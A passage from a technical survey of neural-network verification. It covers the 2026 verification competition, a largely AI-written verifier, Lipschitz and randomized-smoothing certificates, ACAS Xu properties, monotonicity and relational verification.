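| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Verifiers sometimes report a property as true without proving it. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme ones by optimisation, and returns "true" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. NNV and n2v include methods that produce proofs, but also a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

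α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021, settled 94 per cent of the tasks. That is an impressive engineering result, but it would be a mistake to read it as the share of interesting properties that verifiers can now prove. The people who propose the benchmarks choose the networks, radii and time limits, and the entrants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking. The α,β-CROWN team alone proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24. Nearly a third of the tasks come from one benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants) each. And SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, settled 46 per cent.

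### What limits the size

Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Their verifier proved properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300. Some of those proofs took days, and some attempts never finished. The 2026 competition still includes these networks and allows 116 seconds per property.

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the largest language models. The 18 tasks for VGG-16 range from altering a single pixel to altering all 150,528 input values. The competition also includes two vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the architecture that language models use. One has two layers and the other has three. Both have fewer than 80,000 parameters and classify about 60 per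 cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team made them small because transformers are hard to verify, and also replaced one standard component with a simpler one.

A network's parameter count is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. Some networks in the competition have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed linear bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had just one hidden layer. Memory was the obstacle, since the calculation needed about 27 gigabytes on a single GPU. Splitting it across two GPUs halved the memory needed on each. The two researchers also found that α-CROWN's adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound.

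The number of units that can change state within the precondition matters more. Relusplitter, a benchmark by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, shows this. It takes a network and a property and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch on and off. The rewrite doesn't change whether the property is true, but it makes the property harder to prove.

Training can help by producing networks with tighter bounds, but α,β-CROWN still left about 5 per cent of the robustness questions on the six certified image classifiers undecided. Konstantin Kaulen made a competition benchmark from these questions, and the 60 used in the competition include 18 of the undecided ones. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for this line of research, since better training is of limited value if nobody can establish the guarantees in a reasonable time.

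Shrinking the precondition also makes verification easier, but it widens the relevance gap. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a network has to recognise indoor objects when the camera moves, and the movements include shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees. Proofs about such small movements can be useful for comparing verifiers, but a robot's camera moves much further in ordinary use.

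### An AI-written verifier, and how to check one

Vibecheck, which came second, was written largely by an AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they described what they wanted and the AI wrote the code. The program combines interval-like methods, α-CROWN-style slopes and integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers call "maybe new". Bak is also one of the competition's organisers and knew the benchmarks well. Even so, the same university's conventionally written verifier, nnenum, which won the first competition in 2020, came eleventh with 58 incorrect or unsupported answers, compared with none for Vibecheck.

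That zero is good evidence that Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples are real, but weaker evidence that all 1,947 of its "true" answers are correct. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Agate's 955 failures, for instance, came largely from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A false "true" is much harder to catch, because for most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organisers mark "true" as wrong only if another verifier produces a valid counterexample, so the error goes unnoticed if none does. The results of verifiers written by people have the same limitation.

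Two of the benchmarks address this problem by using tasks whose answers their designers already know. SAT ReLU turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas into networks, using an encoding like the one above. SoundnessBench includes networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. A verifier that reports that a property holds when it has a planted counterexample is unsound, whatever the other entrants answer. The organisers have not yet made these answers the official standard for scoring, but they say they will explore doing so.

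A more thorough solution is to make the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the worked network's case where y = 2x₁, a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would need 2x₁ > 2.5. Multiplying the precondition x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts this. The verifier only has to record the multiplier, and the checker only has to do the multiplication. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built a checker on this principle and proved it sound. Users would then no longer need to trust the verifier's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not require them yet.

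### Real numbers and rounded ones

Rounding can undermine a proof in the verifier as well as in the deployed network. The verifier's own calculations may round a bound the wrong way, and few verifiers guard against this fully. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point error, but as of 2026 they claim this only for calculations on CPUs, whereas current verifiers get much of their speed from GPUs.

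Rounding also makes competitions harder to judge. Suppose the worked network has the true specification y ≤ 2.00005. Earlier competitions applied a small tolerance to the constraints to allow for harmless rounding. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a verifier could have submitted x₁ = 1.00005 and x₂ = 0, which lies just outside the permitted range and gives y = 2.0001. The organisers could then have accepted both a proof of the property and a counterexample to it.

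Under the 2026 rules, the input has to meet the precondition exactly, so this counterexample fails. The organisers run each submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program and check the output without any tolerance. If the output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a verifier that answered "true". In the example, x₁ = 1 gives y = 2, which misses by 0.00005, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both get full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes the scoring reproducible, but the standard program also rounds, and a borderline input might fall on the other side of the limit on another machine. SoundnessBench does not resolve this, since its planted counterexamples test for unsound verifiers in general, not specifically for rounding.

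The alternative is to verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents a way to specify properties of neural networks written in C and reason directly about their floating-point operations. It introduces 912 verification tasks, covering individual activation functions, common layers and complete networks, and tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. The largest network has about 170,000 parameters, roughly 1/800 as many as VGG-16.

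## Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

Branch and bound becomes computationally demanding because it has to track individual ReLU units as they switch on and off. Limiting how fast the network's output can change can certify local robustness with less computation. Researchers have certified networks with two billion parameters this way, more than ten times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

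### From a slope to a radius

A function f is *L-Lipschitz* if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a network is the smallest L for which the output never changes by more than L times the change in input. Distances in this section are ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

Suppose a classifier chooses class c by a margin of at least m over every other class, and each margin changes at a rate of at most L as the input changes. Changing the input by r then lowers each margin by at most L · r, so no change smaller than m/L can alter the decision.

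The simplest way to find L for a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers. The constant of a weight matrix is its *spectral norm*, the most it can stretch any vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so it doesn't raise the product. Three layers of spectral norm 2 therefore give the list of scores a bound of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The margin between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the list, because if one score rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the list moves by √2 and the margin by 2. The bound for the margin is 8√2, or about 11.3, so a margin of 2 gives a certified radius of 2/11.3, or about 0.18.

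*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that once engineers know L, certifying an input takes a single run of the network. That run already produces the margin, and the same L applies to every input.

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness without a bound on how fast the network's output can change. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. A network built to be 1-Lipschitz had a margin of only 0.34, but this was enough to certify its prediction within a radius of about 0.24.

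### Why the product is too high

Multiplying spectral norms always gives a valid bound, but often a very high one. In the braking controller, the first layer has a spectral norm of 3.30 and the second 8.06, so the product is 26.6. The controller's steepest slope is 8 over all inputs and 5.1 over inputs that meet the engineers' precondition. The product is too high because the first layer amplifies changes mostly into h₁, while the second layer responds mostly to h₂, so the layers' largest amplifications never combine. A deep network can have a mismatch like this at every layer, and the overestimates multiply.

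Computing the constant exactly takes exponential time with known methods. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes semidefinite programming, a technique for optimising over matrices, as a leading efficient alternative. The best-known version, LipSDP, uses a fact that the product ignores. When the input of a ReLU unit changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δh between 0 and Δz, so Δh(Δz − Δh) is never negative. LipSDP gives each unit i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and searches for the smallest L such that

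‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖²/L² ≥ the sum over all units of 2λᵢΔhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ),

where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. The right-hand side is never negative, so ‖Δy‖ can't exceed L‖Δx‖. For the braking controller, multipliers of 1/24 for h₁ and 1 for h₂ prove L = 8, which is the exact constant.

However, the matrices grow with the network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods of this kind have severe scaling problems on deep and wide networks and are much less scalable than the simple product. Researchers are still developing versions that need less computation. One of them, EP-LipSDP, turns the search into an eigenvalue problem without loosening the bound, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026).

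### Networks built to change slowly

A tighter bound can't help if the network's true Lipschitz constant is large, so many researchers design the layers to limit it. They favour orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Each of these matrices has a spectral norm of exactly 1, and so does any product of them.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain orthogonal weight matrices. Training can penalise departures from orthogonality, which usually makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. A fixed formula can convert any weight matrix into an orthogonal one. Finally, the training program can use only steps that lead from one orthogonal matrix to another. Training also has to reward large margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins gets correct but useless certificates.

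Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, took the last approach and replaced the usual convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of part of the data. Their results include the full-sized ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Images | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
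| CIFAR-10, with AI-generated training images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with AI-generated training images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These figures are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results for CIFAR-10 in the earlier table. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 0.43, which is about three times as large as 36/255.

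The software that computes such certificates can be wrong even when the theorem is right. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference program for GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Several methods also estimate spectral norms with the usual procedure, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

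### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate without examining the network's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the radius formula that later work builds on in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method turns a *base classifier* f into a *smoothed classifier* g. For an input x, g returns the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of x, which are made by adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value.

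To certify one image, Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. They run f on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. From the count they compute p, a cautious lower estimate of the class's true share. The estimate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high.
4. If p is above ½, they certify the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise they abstain.

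Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16. For p to reach 0.99, f has to return the same output for about 99.1 per cent of the 100,000 copies.

The proof considers what happens when an attacker shifts x by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts too, and some of the copies may change class. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the other class on the far side, so the cloud moves straight towards it. For that f, the share falls from p to

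Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a shift of 1 lowers the share from 99 to 63 per cent, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50 per cent. No other f with the same p has a larger drop for the same shift, so g keeps its decision within the radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone isn't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

Brau and colleagues show that the randomized smoothing guarantee follows from the same margin argument. For any classifier f, Φ⁻¹ of a class's share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. With two classes, Φ⁻¹ of the leading class's share p is 0 at a tie, so dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

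The certificate holds with high probability for g but does not cover f, which may still change its answer after a tiny change to the input. An operator who certifies g and then deploys f to save time therefore has no guarantee. Because g can only be estimated by sampling, the deployed program takes a vote over fewer samples than certification uses and abstains if the result is close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can stay inside the certified radius and still bring the vote close enough to a tie that the program often abstains.

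Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1 per cent error rate is too high for security-critical uses, and that thousands of runs per image take too much computation. The first objection seems weaker, because Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the permitted error rate. If all 100,000 copies agree, for example, cutting the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Computing time is a more serious problem, since Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, by replacing much of the sampling with an analytic approximation. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote and subtracts an allowance for its errors. This removes sampling at the time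 of use but makes the guarantee depend on that allowance.

Smoothing also needs a base classifier that copes with heavy noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, placed a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier and retrained neither. *DensePure* (2022) improved on their results with the same two models. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on images that the diffusion model had cleaned badly. Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably since 2019:

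| Work | Year | Guarantee | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | high probability | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | high probability | 71% | – | – |
| *DensePure* | 2022 | high probability | 77.8% | 67.0% | 25.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2025 | high probability | 74% | 64% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues | 2026 | certain | – | 22.4% | – |

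Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so their figures have a standard error of four or five percentage points and are too imprecise to show which smoothing method is best. But the gap between smoothing and the Lipschitz network at radius 1 is far too large to be due to chance. For now, researchers who want a guarantee without sampling error lose a lot of accuracy.

### Many dimensions

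A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. If each runs from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, a radius of 1.16 allows each value to change by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is three quarters of one grey level in 255. A concentrated change can be more visible. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1 allows ten pixels to change by 80 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8.

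Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of dimensions, gives the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees. Smoothing therefore needs an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 to guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at this resolution. With 100,000 samples, the ℓ2 radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if the network assigns every noisy copy the same class, so σ would have to be at least 3.2. Noise with a standard deviation more than three times the brightness range would obscure almost any photograph.

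Other kinds of noise don't remove this obstacle. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved that for a broad class of noise the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d or faster. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives a similar limit for every smoothing method that uses only the vote share p. A certificate that uses more information about the base classifier can exceed that limit, but the one such procedure the paper discusses was 100 times slower.

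Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a picture from 224 to 56 pixels a side averages each block of sixteen pixels into one and cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can rise with resolution. This depends on neighbouring pixels largely repeating one another, so it wouldn't help if each extra input carried separate information. Raising σ also shrinks the region of inputs that g assigns to some classes. In examples from *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), a class's region eventually vanishes as σ grows, and the largest certifiable radius falls as the dimension rises.

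### A stable answer can be wrong

A Lipschitz bound covers every possible input, whereas proofs of local robustness cover only balls around particular photographs. But the bound guarantees only that nearby inputs receive similar outputs, and neither kind of proof shows that any of those outputs is correct.

Stability is sometimes close to what people want. In the braking controller, each metre of error in the measured distance changes the braking order by at most one percentage point, and an engineer worried about small sensor errors can use that bound directly. But suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the sensor reports 40 metres when the obstacle is 10 metres away. The bound allows the order to change by up to 30 points. The order changes by 20, from 20 per cent braking to none, so the car doesn't brake even though the bound holds.

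Rewarding stability by itself can also mislead researchers. Many papers on smoothing report the *average certified radius*, which counts a misclassified image as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right on some images, and its certified radius on those images is limited only by the number of noise samples. Sun, Mao and colleagues also found that existing training methods had raised the average while making networks less robust on hard images. They matched or beat the best published averages on CIFAR-10 partly by discarding hard images during training.

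### Tasks that need abrupt changes

If a network classifies "the payment is approved" and "the payment is not approved" correctly, each by a margin of m, its signed margin changes from +m to −m between them. If the margin changes at a rate of at most L, the sentences must be at least 2m/L apart. Each sentence has a certified radius of m/L, so the two radii can add up to no more than the distance between the sentences. If adding "not" changes the network's input only slightly, a network that classifies both sentences correctly can't have a large certified radius around either.

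The same constraint applies to images, but it allows a larger radius. Changing 20 pixels to turn the MNIST 3 into a 5 moves the image by up to 4.5 in ℓ2, which leaves room for a radius of about 2 around each. For text, a different distance measure doesn't solve the problem. Brau and colleagues describe Lipschitz certificates that count edits to the text, but the two payment sentences differ by one inserted word, so a certificate for all single-word edits would require the same answer for both.

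Transformers pose a further difficulty because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from others, with weights that depend on products of the tokens' own vectors, so the layer's sensitivity can grow without limit as those vectors get larger. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that enforcing a finite constant would prevent attention from switching sharply between tokens, which they consider necessary for algorithmic tasks.

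In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a Lipschitz bound on a model with 145 million parameters by modifying attention and limiting the weights. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21.2 per cent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. A constrained model matched the ordinary one only when the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, which makes any certified radius effectively zero.

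The experiment is better evidence about the bound than about language. Newhouse and colleagues combined the bounds of individual components, much like the product of spectral norms, and the model's actual behaviour was far from the worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A tighter calculation might therefore certify much more, but it could not remove the conflict over "not". The same conflict arises when researchers smooth over words instead of pixels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certified a smoothed safety detector for prompts against an average of about two changed tokens, but changing one token can reverse a request.

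## Output ranges, monotonicity and comparisons between inputs

Some networks take measured quantities as inputs, such as distance, speed or income. A formula about these quantities is meaningful on its own, so engineers can write a useful specification without labelled examples and without deciding what counts as a small change to an input. The best-studied case comes from aviation.

### ACAS Xu

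ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right, or it reports "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The original design looked up the advice in a 2-gigabyte table. An early prototype replaced the table with neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes, and Katz and colleagues verified properties of those networks.

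The advice depends on seven quantities:

- the distance ρ to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction θ in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed v₁
- the intruder's speed v₂
- the time τ until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory.

The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine chosen values of τ and the five possible previous advisories. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, takes the other five quantities as inputs, and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

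The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated nine properties for the networks, according to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Katz and colleagues tested ten. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, its precondition is

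1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980, v₂ ≥ 960.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the system advises a turn. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on.

Property 8 concerns a single network, for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds of remaining vertical separation. The intruder is behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading:

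0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v₁ ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v₂ ≤ 1200.

Here the network should either output "clear of conflict" or repeat "weak left". The verifier found a counterexample, an input for which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

Across the ten properties, the researchers proved 130 of 171 network-property combinations, found counterexamples to 36, and ran out of time on five. Property 2 accounts for 35 of the 36 counterexamples. It requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged the violations acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 was therefore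 stricter than the engineers wanted.

### From good advice to no collisions

Proving Property 3 may also establish little about whether the aircraft will collide. At the speeds in its precondition, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they pass within a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. If both are at the same altitude, the turn comes far too late to keep them 500 feet apart, the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision. Safety depends on the advice the networks gave earlier in the encounter.

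A proof of collision avoidance therefore has to cover the *closed loop*, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, the positions change, and the network gives new advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, modelled this loop in one-second steps. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

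Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all the states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, with no vertical separation, into small cells.
2. For each cell, use the equations of motion to compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep the states where the networks would have given the advice that leads into the cell.
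4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

If no chain reaches that starting distance, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, the researchers make the grid finer and try again. The method only runs the networks, so their size and design don't matter, but the number of cells has to stay manageable.

The proof failed for the full range of speeds. On finer grids, Bak and Tran found encounters in which the aircraft also collided under the original networks, without rounding. Katz and colleagues had proved most of their properties for these original networks. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) later proposed closed-loop properties of this system as a benchmark.

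Another approach builds the physics into the network that the verifier checks. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 competition benchmark, cersyve, with nine control tasks of two to six state variables. Its networks combine the controller, the equations of motion and a *safety certificate*, a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove two inequalities over the whole permitted range of states: every state marked safe obeys the safety constraint, and the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Together they imply that a system starting in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, provided the equations describe the real system.

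### Ranges and physical laws

Engineers often want a network's output to stay within limits. Three networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Their "if-then" properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall in given ranges. In another benchmark, networks predict how to operate a power grid, and the task is to check whether a prediction can break a physical rule by more than a set tolerance. One such rule is that the net power at each node must match the flow in the lines connected to it.

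The power rules involve sines, cosines and squares, whereas most early verifiers accepted only postconditions that were linear in the network's outputs. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, extended verification to some nonlinear ones. In one example, a network predicts the next state of a pendulum slowed by friction. The pendulum's energy is

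E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, h its height, l its length and ω its angular velocity. Friction can only remove energy, so the specification requires that E(next state) ≤ E(current state) for every permitted state. To prove this, the verifier encloses the nonlinear expression in a slightly larger convex set, over which it can find the maximum efficiently. Like interval bounds, this method is sound but incomplete.

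This specification needs no labelled data because its formula comes from physics. But a network that always predicts that the pendulum is hanging motionless at its lowest point would satisfy it.

Qin and colleagues also wrote a specification that treats some misclassifications as worse than others. They note that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable in a self-driving car, but mistaking a tree for another car is not. The specification limits the average distance from the true label, weighted by the network's probabilities. The distances come from a table that a person has to choose, so the specification reflects what the labels mean only as well as the table does.

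### Monotonicity

A network is *monotone* in an input if raising that input, with all others fixed, never lowers the output. Formally, for all x and x′ that differ only in input i,

if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

For outputs that should never rise, the second inequality points the other way.

A monotonicity check finds a fault in the braking controller, b = max(0, 3v − d) − 8·max(0, v − 20). Braking correctly never increases as the obstacle gets further away, because d appears only in the first term and can only lower it. But braking should also never decrease as the closing speed rises, and with the obstacle 10 metres away it falls from 50 per cent at 20 m/s to 25 per cent at 25 m/s. Both values satisfy the engineers' specification of at least 20 per cent, so their proof did not reveal the fault.

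A verifier can check that a ReLU network is monotone in xᵢ by confirming that the network's slope in that direction is not negative on any of its linear pieces. Alternatively, the verifier can run two copies of the network side by side and search for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity.

Engineers can also build monotonicity into the network. If every weight is zero or positive, raising an input never lowers any weighted sum. Raising a weighted sum never lowers its ReLU value, so the network's output never falls, however large the network is. If the output should fall as an input rises, engineers feed in the negative of that input. Inputs with no required direction can have first-layer weights of either sign, as long as the later weights are not negative.

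This restriction limits what the network can represent. With ReLU units and no negative weights after the first layer, the output is convex, so its slope can never decrease as an input rises. Such a network can't represent a credit score that rises with income up to £50,000 and then levels off. One refinement adds units that compute min(0, z), which are also monotone but concave. With income x in thousands of pounds, 50 + min(0, x − 50) equals x up to 50 and then stays at 50. Another uses a slope bound like those in the previous section. If the slope of an unrestricted network g in xᵢ always lies between −L and L, then g(x) + L·xᵢ is monotone in xᵢ, because the added term offsets any downward slope.

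The competition includes monotonicity properties for several practical tasks. One is cardinality estimation, in which a network predicts how many rows a database query will return. A search for customers aged 20 to 40 can't match fewer rows than a search for customers aged 20 to 30. If the network's estimate falls when the range widens, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, and engineers can tell without counting any rows. The component-lifetime benchmark also tests monotonicity, but only for shifts of 5 to 20 per cent around points picked from a test data set, so those proofs cover only inputs near those points.

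### Comparing several runs

Monotonicity is a relational property, but most verifiers were built for one network with one input. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, show how to use them for relational properties anyway, by assembling one larger network:

1. A small network turns each point w of a box into the inputs that the property compares.
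2. Identical copies of the original network f process these inputs.
3. Another small network turns the results into a number that is zero or more exactly when the property holds for those inputs.

The verifier then has to prove that this number is at least zero for every w in the box. Boetius and Leue build the small networks by hand, without training, from simple parts such as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

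The result still depends on a correct formula. In Boetius and Leue's printed definition of monotonicity, the second input has a larger value of xᵢ, but its other values may also differ. Taken literally, this means any two inputs with the same xᵢ must receive the same output, so only a network whose output doesn't depend on the other values can satisfy the definition. Requiring the other values to be the same in both inputs corrects this.

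*Global robustness* covers every pair of nearby inputs in a permitted range, not only those near a chosen example. Katz and colleagues defined it as a limit on how much the network's scores may change between the two inputs. They didn't require both inputs to get the same label, because any classifier that uses more than one label would fail on nearby inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels. They could prove the property only for small networks, because the proof needs two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and must cover a much larger set of inputs.

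Newer methods are more efficient because they track the difference between the two runs. Suppose two runs of the braking controller have the same speed and their distances differ by at most 1 metre. The earlier interval calculation puts b between −20 and 75 in each run, which allows a difference of 95. Tracking the difference lowers that bound to 1, because 3v − d differs by at most 1 between the runs and v − 20 is the same in both.

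Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* for a form of global robustness based on confidence, the probability the network gives its chosen class. If two nearby inputs both receive confident labels, the labels must agree. An earlier definition also ruled out cases where a small input change turns a confident label into a different, uncertain one. The researchers found that definition too strict even for networks that seemed secure. The looser rule makes sense where people review uncertain cases, but a network that is never confident satisfies it trivially.

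The best earlier method for this kind of property handled networks with up to 15 ReLU units. Athavale and colleagues handled networks with 500 units, deeper networks with six layers of 50 units, and inputs of up to 561 numbers. Their tests included networks that classify particles at CERN and networks that recognise human activity on wearable devices.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, apply case splitting to the differences between two runs of a network. If the input of a ReLU unit differs by Δ between the runs, and Δ lies between −1 and 1, a standard linear bound allows the unit's outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when Δ is 0. Treating positive and negative Δ separately avoids this, because the difference in outputs then lies between 0 and Δ. On 817 problems, including ACAS Xu, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, their method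 solved more problems in less time than methods that split on individual units. It is still incomplete, because fixing the sign of a difference doesn't determine whether the unit is active in either run.

Relational verification can also check *dependency fairness*, which requires that changing only a protected attribute, such as sex, never changes the decision. The verifier runs one copy of the network for each possible value of the attribute and checks that all copies choose the same class. Boetius and Leue use this property as an example but call it overly simplistic, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network.

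### What the standard language can express

Before a verifier can check any of these properties, someone has to write them in a language it accepts. The standard one is VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like, and the verifier proves the property by showing that none exists. Version 1.0 could refer to only one network with one input and one output. In version 2.0, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, remove most of these limits:

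| Feature | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several runs of one network | Only by merging copies into one file | Yes | Monotonicity, global robustness |
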